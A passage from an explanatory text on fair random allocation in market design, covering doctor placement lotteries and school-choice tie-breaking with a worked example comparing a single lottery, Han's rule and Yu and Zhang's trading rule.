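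The authority then draws lots to decide which of A, B and C goes to the town. That doctor will envy the other two, so freedom from envy holds only before the draw. The regional limits still hold after the draw. If the authority treats the two city places as separate objects, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem applies, and every draw fills each place exactly once.

The proposal assumes that hospitals care only about how many doctors they get, not which ones. The authority must still decide how to divide the doctors fairly among the hospitals, because trading never changes the number each hospital is given in the first step.

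### School seats

Pupils do not own shares of schools, but many school systems give them priority for living nearby or having a sibling at the school. These criteria are coarse, so many pupils tie. Equal priority at every school takes the place of equal endowment. ETE then requires that pupils with the same priorities and the same ranking of schools have the same chances. Equal-priority no envy, the counterpart of EENE, requires that no pupil envy another with the same priorities, even if their rankings differ.

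School systems commonly break ties by lottery and then use deferred acceptance, in which pupils apply to schools in order of preference and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Han (2023), in *A Theory of Fair Random Allocation Under Priorities*, observes that ETE is a weak requirement here, because it does not apply to two pupils whose priorities differ at even one school. He illustrates this with three schools that have one seat each.

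| Pupil | Ranking | Chances of a, b, c with one lottery | Chances of a, b, c under Han's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | b, a, c | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 3 | a, c, b | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 3/4, 0, 1/4 |

Pupils 2 and 3 tie at school a, ahead of pupil 1. Pupils 1 and 2 tie at school b, behind pupil 3. At school c, pupil 2 comes first, then pupil 1, then pupil 3. No two pupils have the same priority at all three schools, so neither ETE nor equal-priority no envy restricts the result.

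Yet the single lottery puts pupil 2 at a disadvantage. Pupil 2 applies to school a only after losing the tie with pupil 1 at school b. A pupil who has lost one tie probably has a poor lottery number, and the same number then decides the tie with pupil 3. Pupil 2 gets school a or better with probability 2/3, compared with 5/6 for pupil 3.

Han therefore compares pupils at each school separately. If two pupils tie at a school and one has some chance of a seat there, the other must have at least as good a chance of a seat at that school or one that the other pupil prefers. His proposed rule combines deferred acceptance with eating at equal speed, and gives both pupils a 3/4 chance. In this example, a separate lottery at each school would do the same. But Han's rule sometimes rewards pupils for misreporting their preferences, while deferred acceptance with a lottery does not.

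Yu and Zhang propose a trading rule instead. At each step, the remaining pupils with the highest priority at a school may trade its seats, and those who tie supply equal amounts. The result is ordinally efficient, and no pupil envies another whose priority is equal or lower at every school. However, a pupil with sibling priority at a school they don't want can trade a seat there to someone from outside the area, even if a neighbour with higher priority than that person wanted it. Yu and Zhang accept that respecting priorities usually matters more than efficiency in school choice. Where it does, they suggest using their equations only in the second stage of a procedure by Onur Kesten and Utku Ünver, where pupils trade chances without violating anyone's priority.
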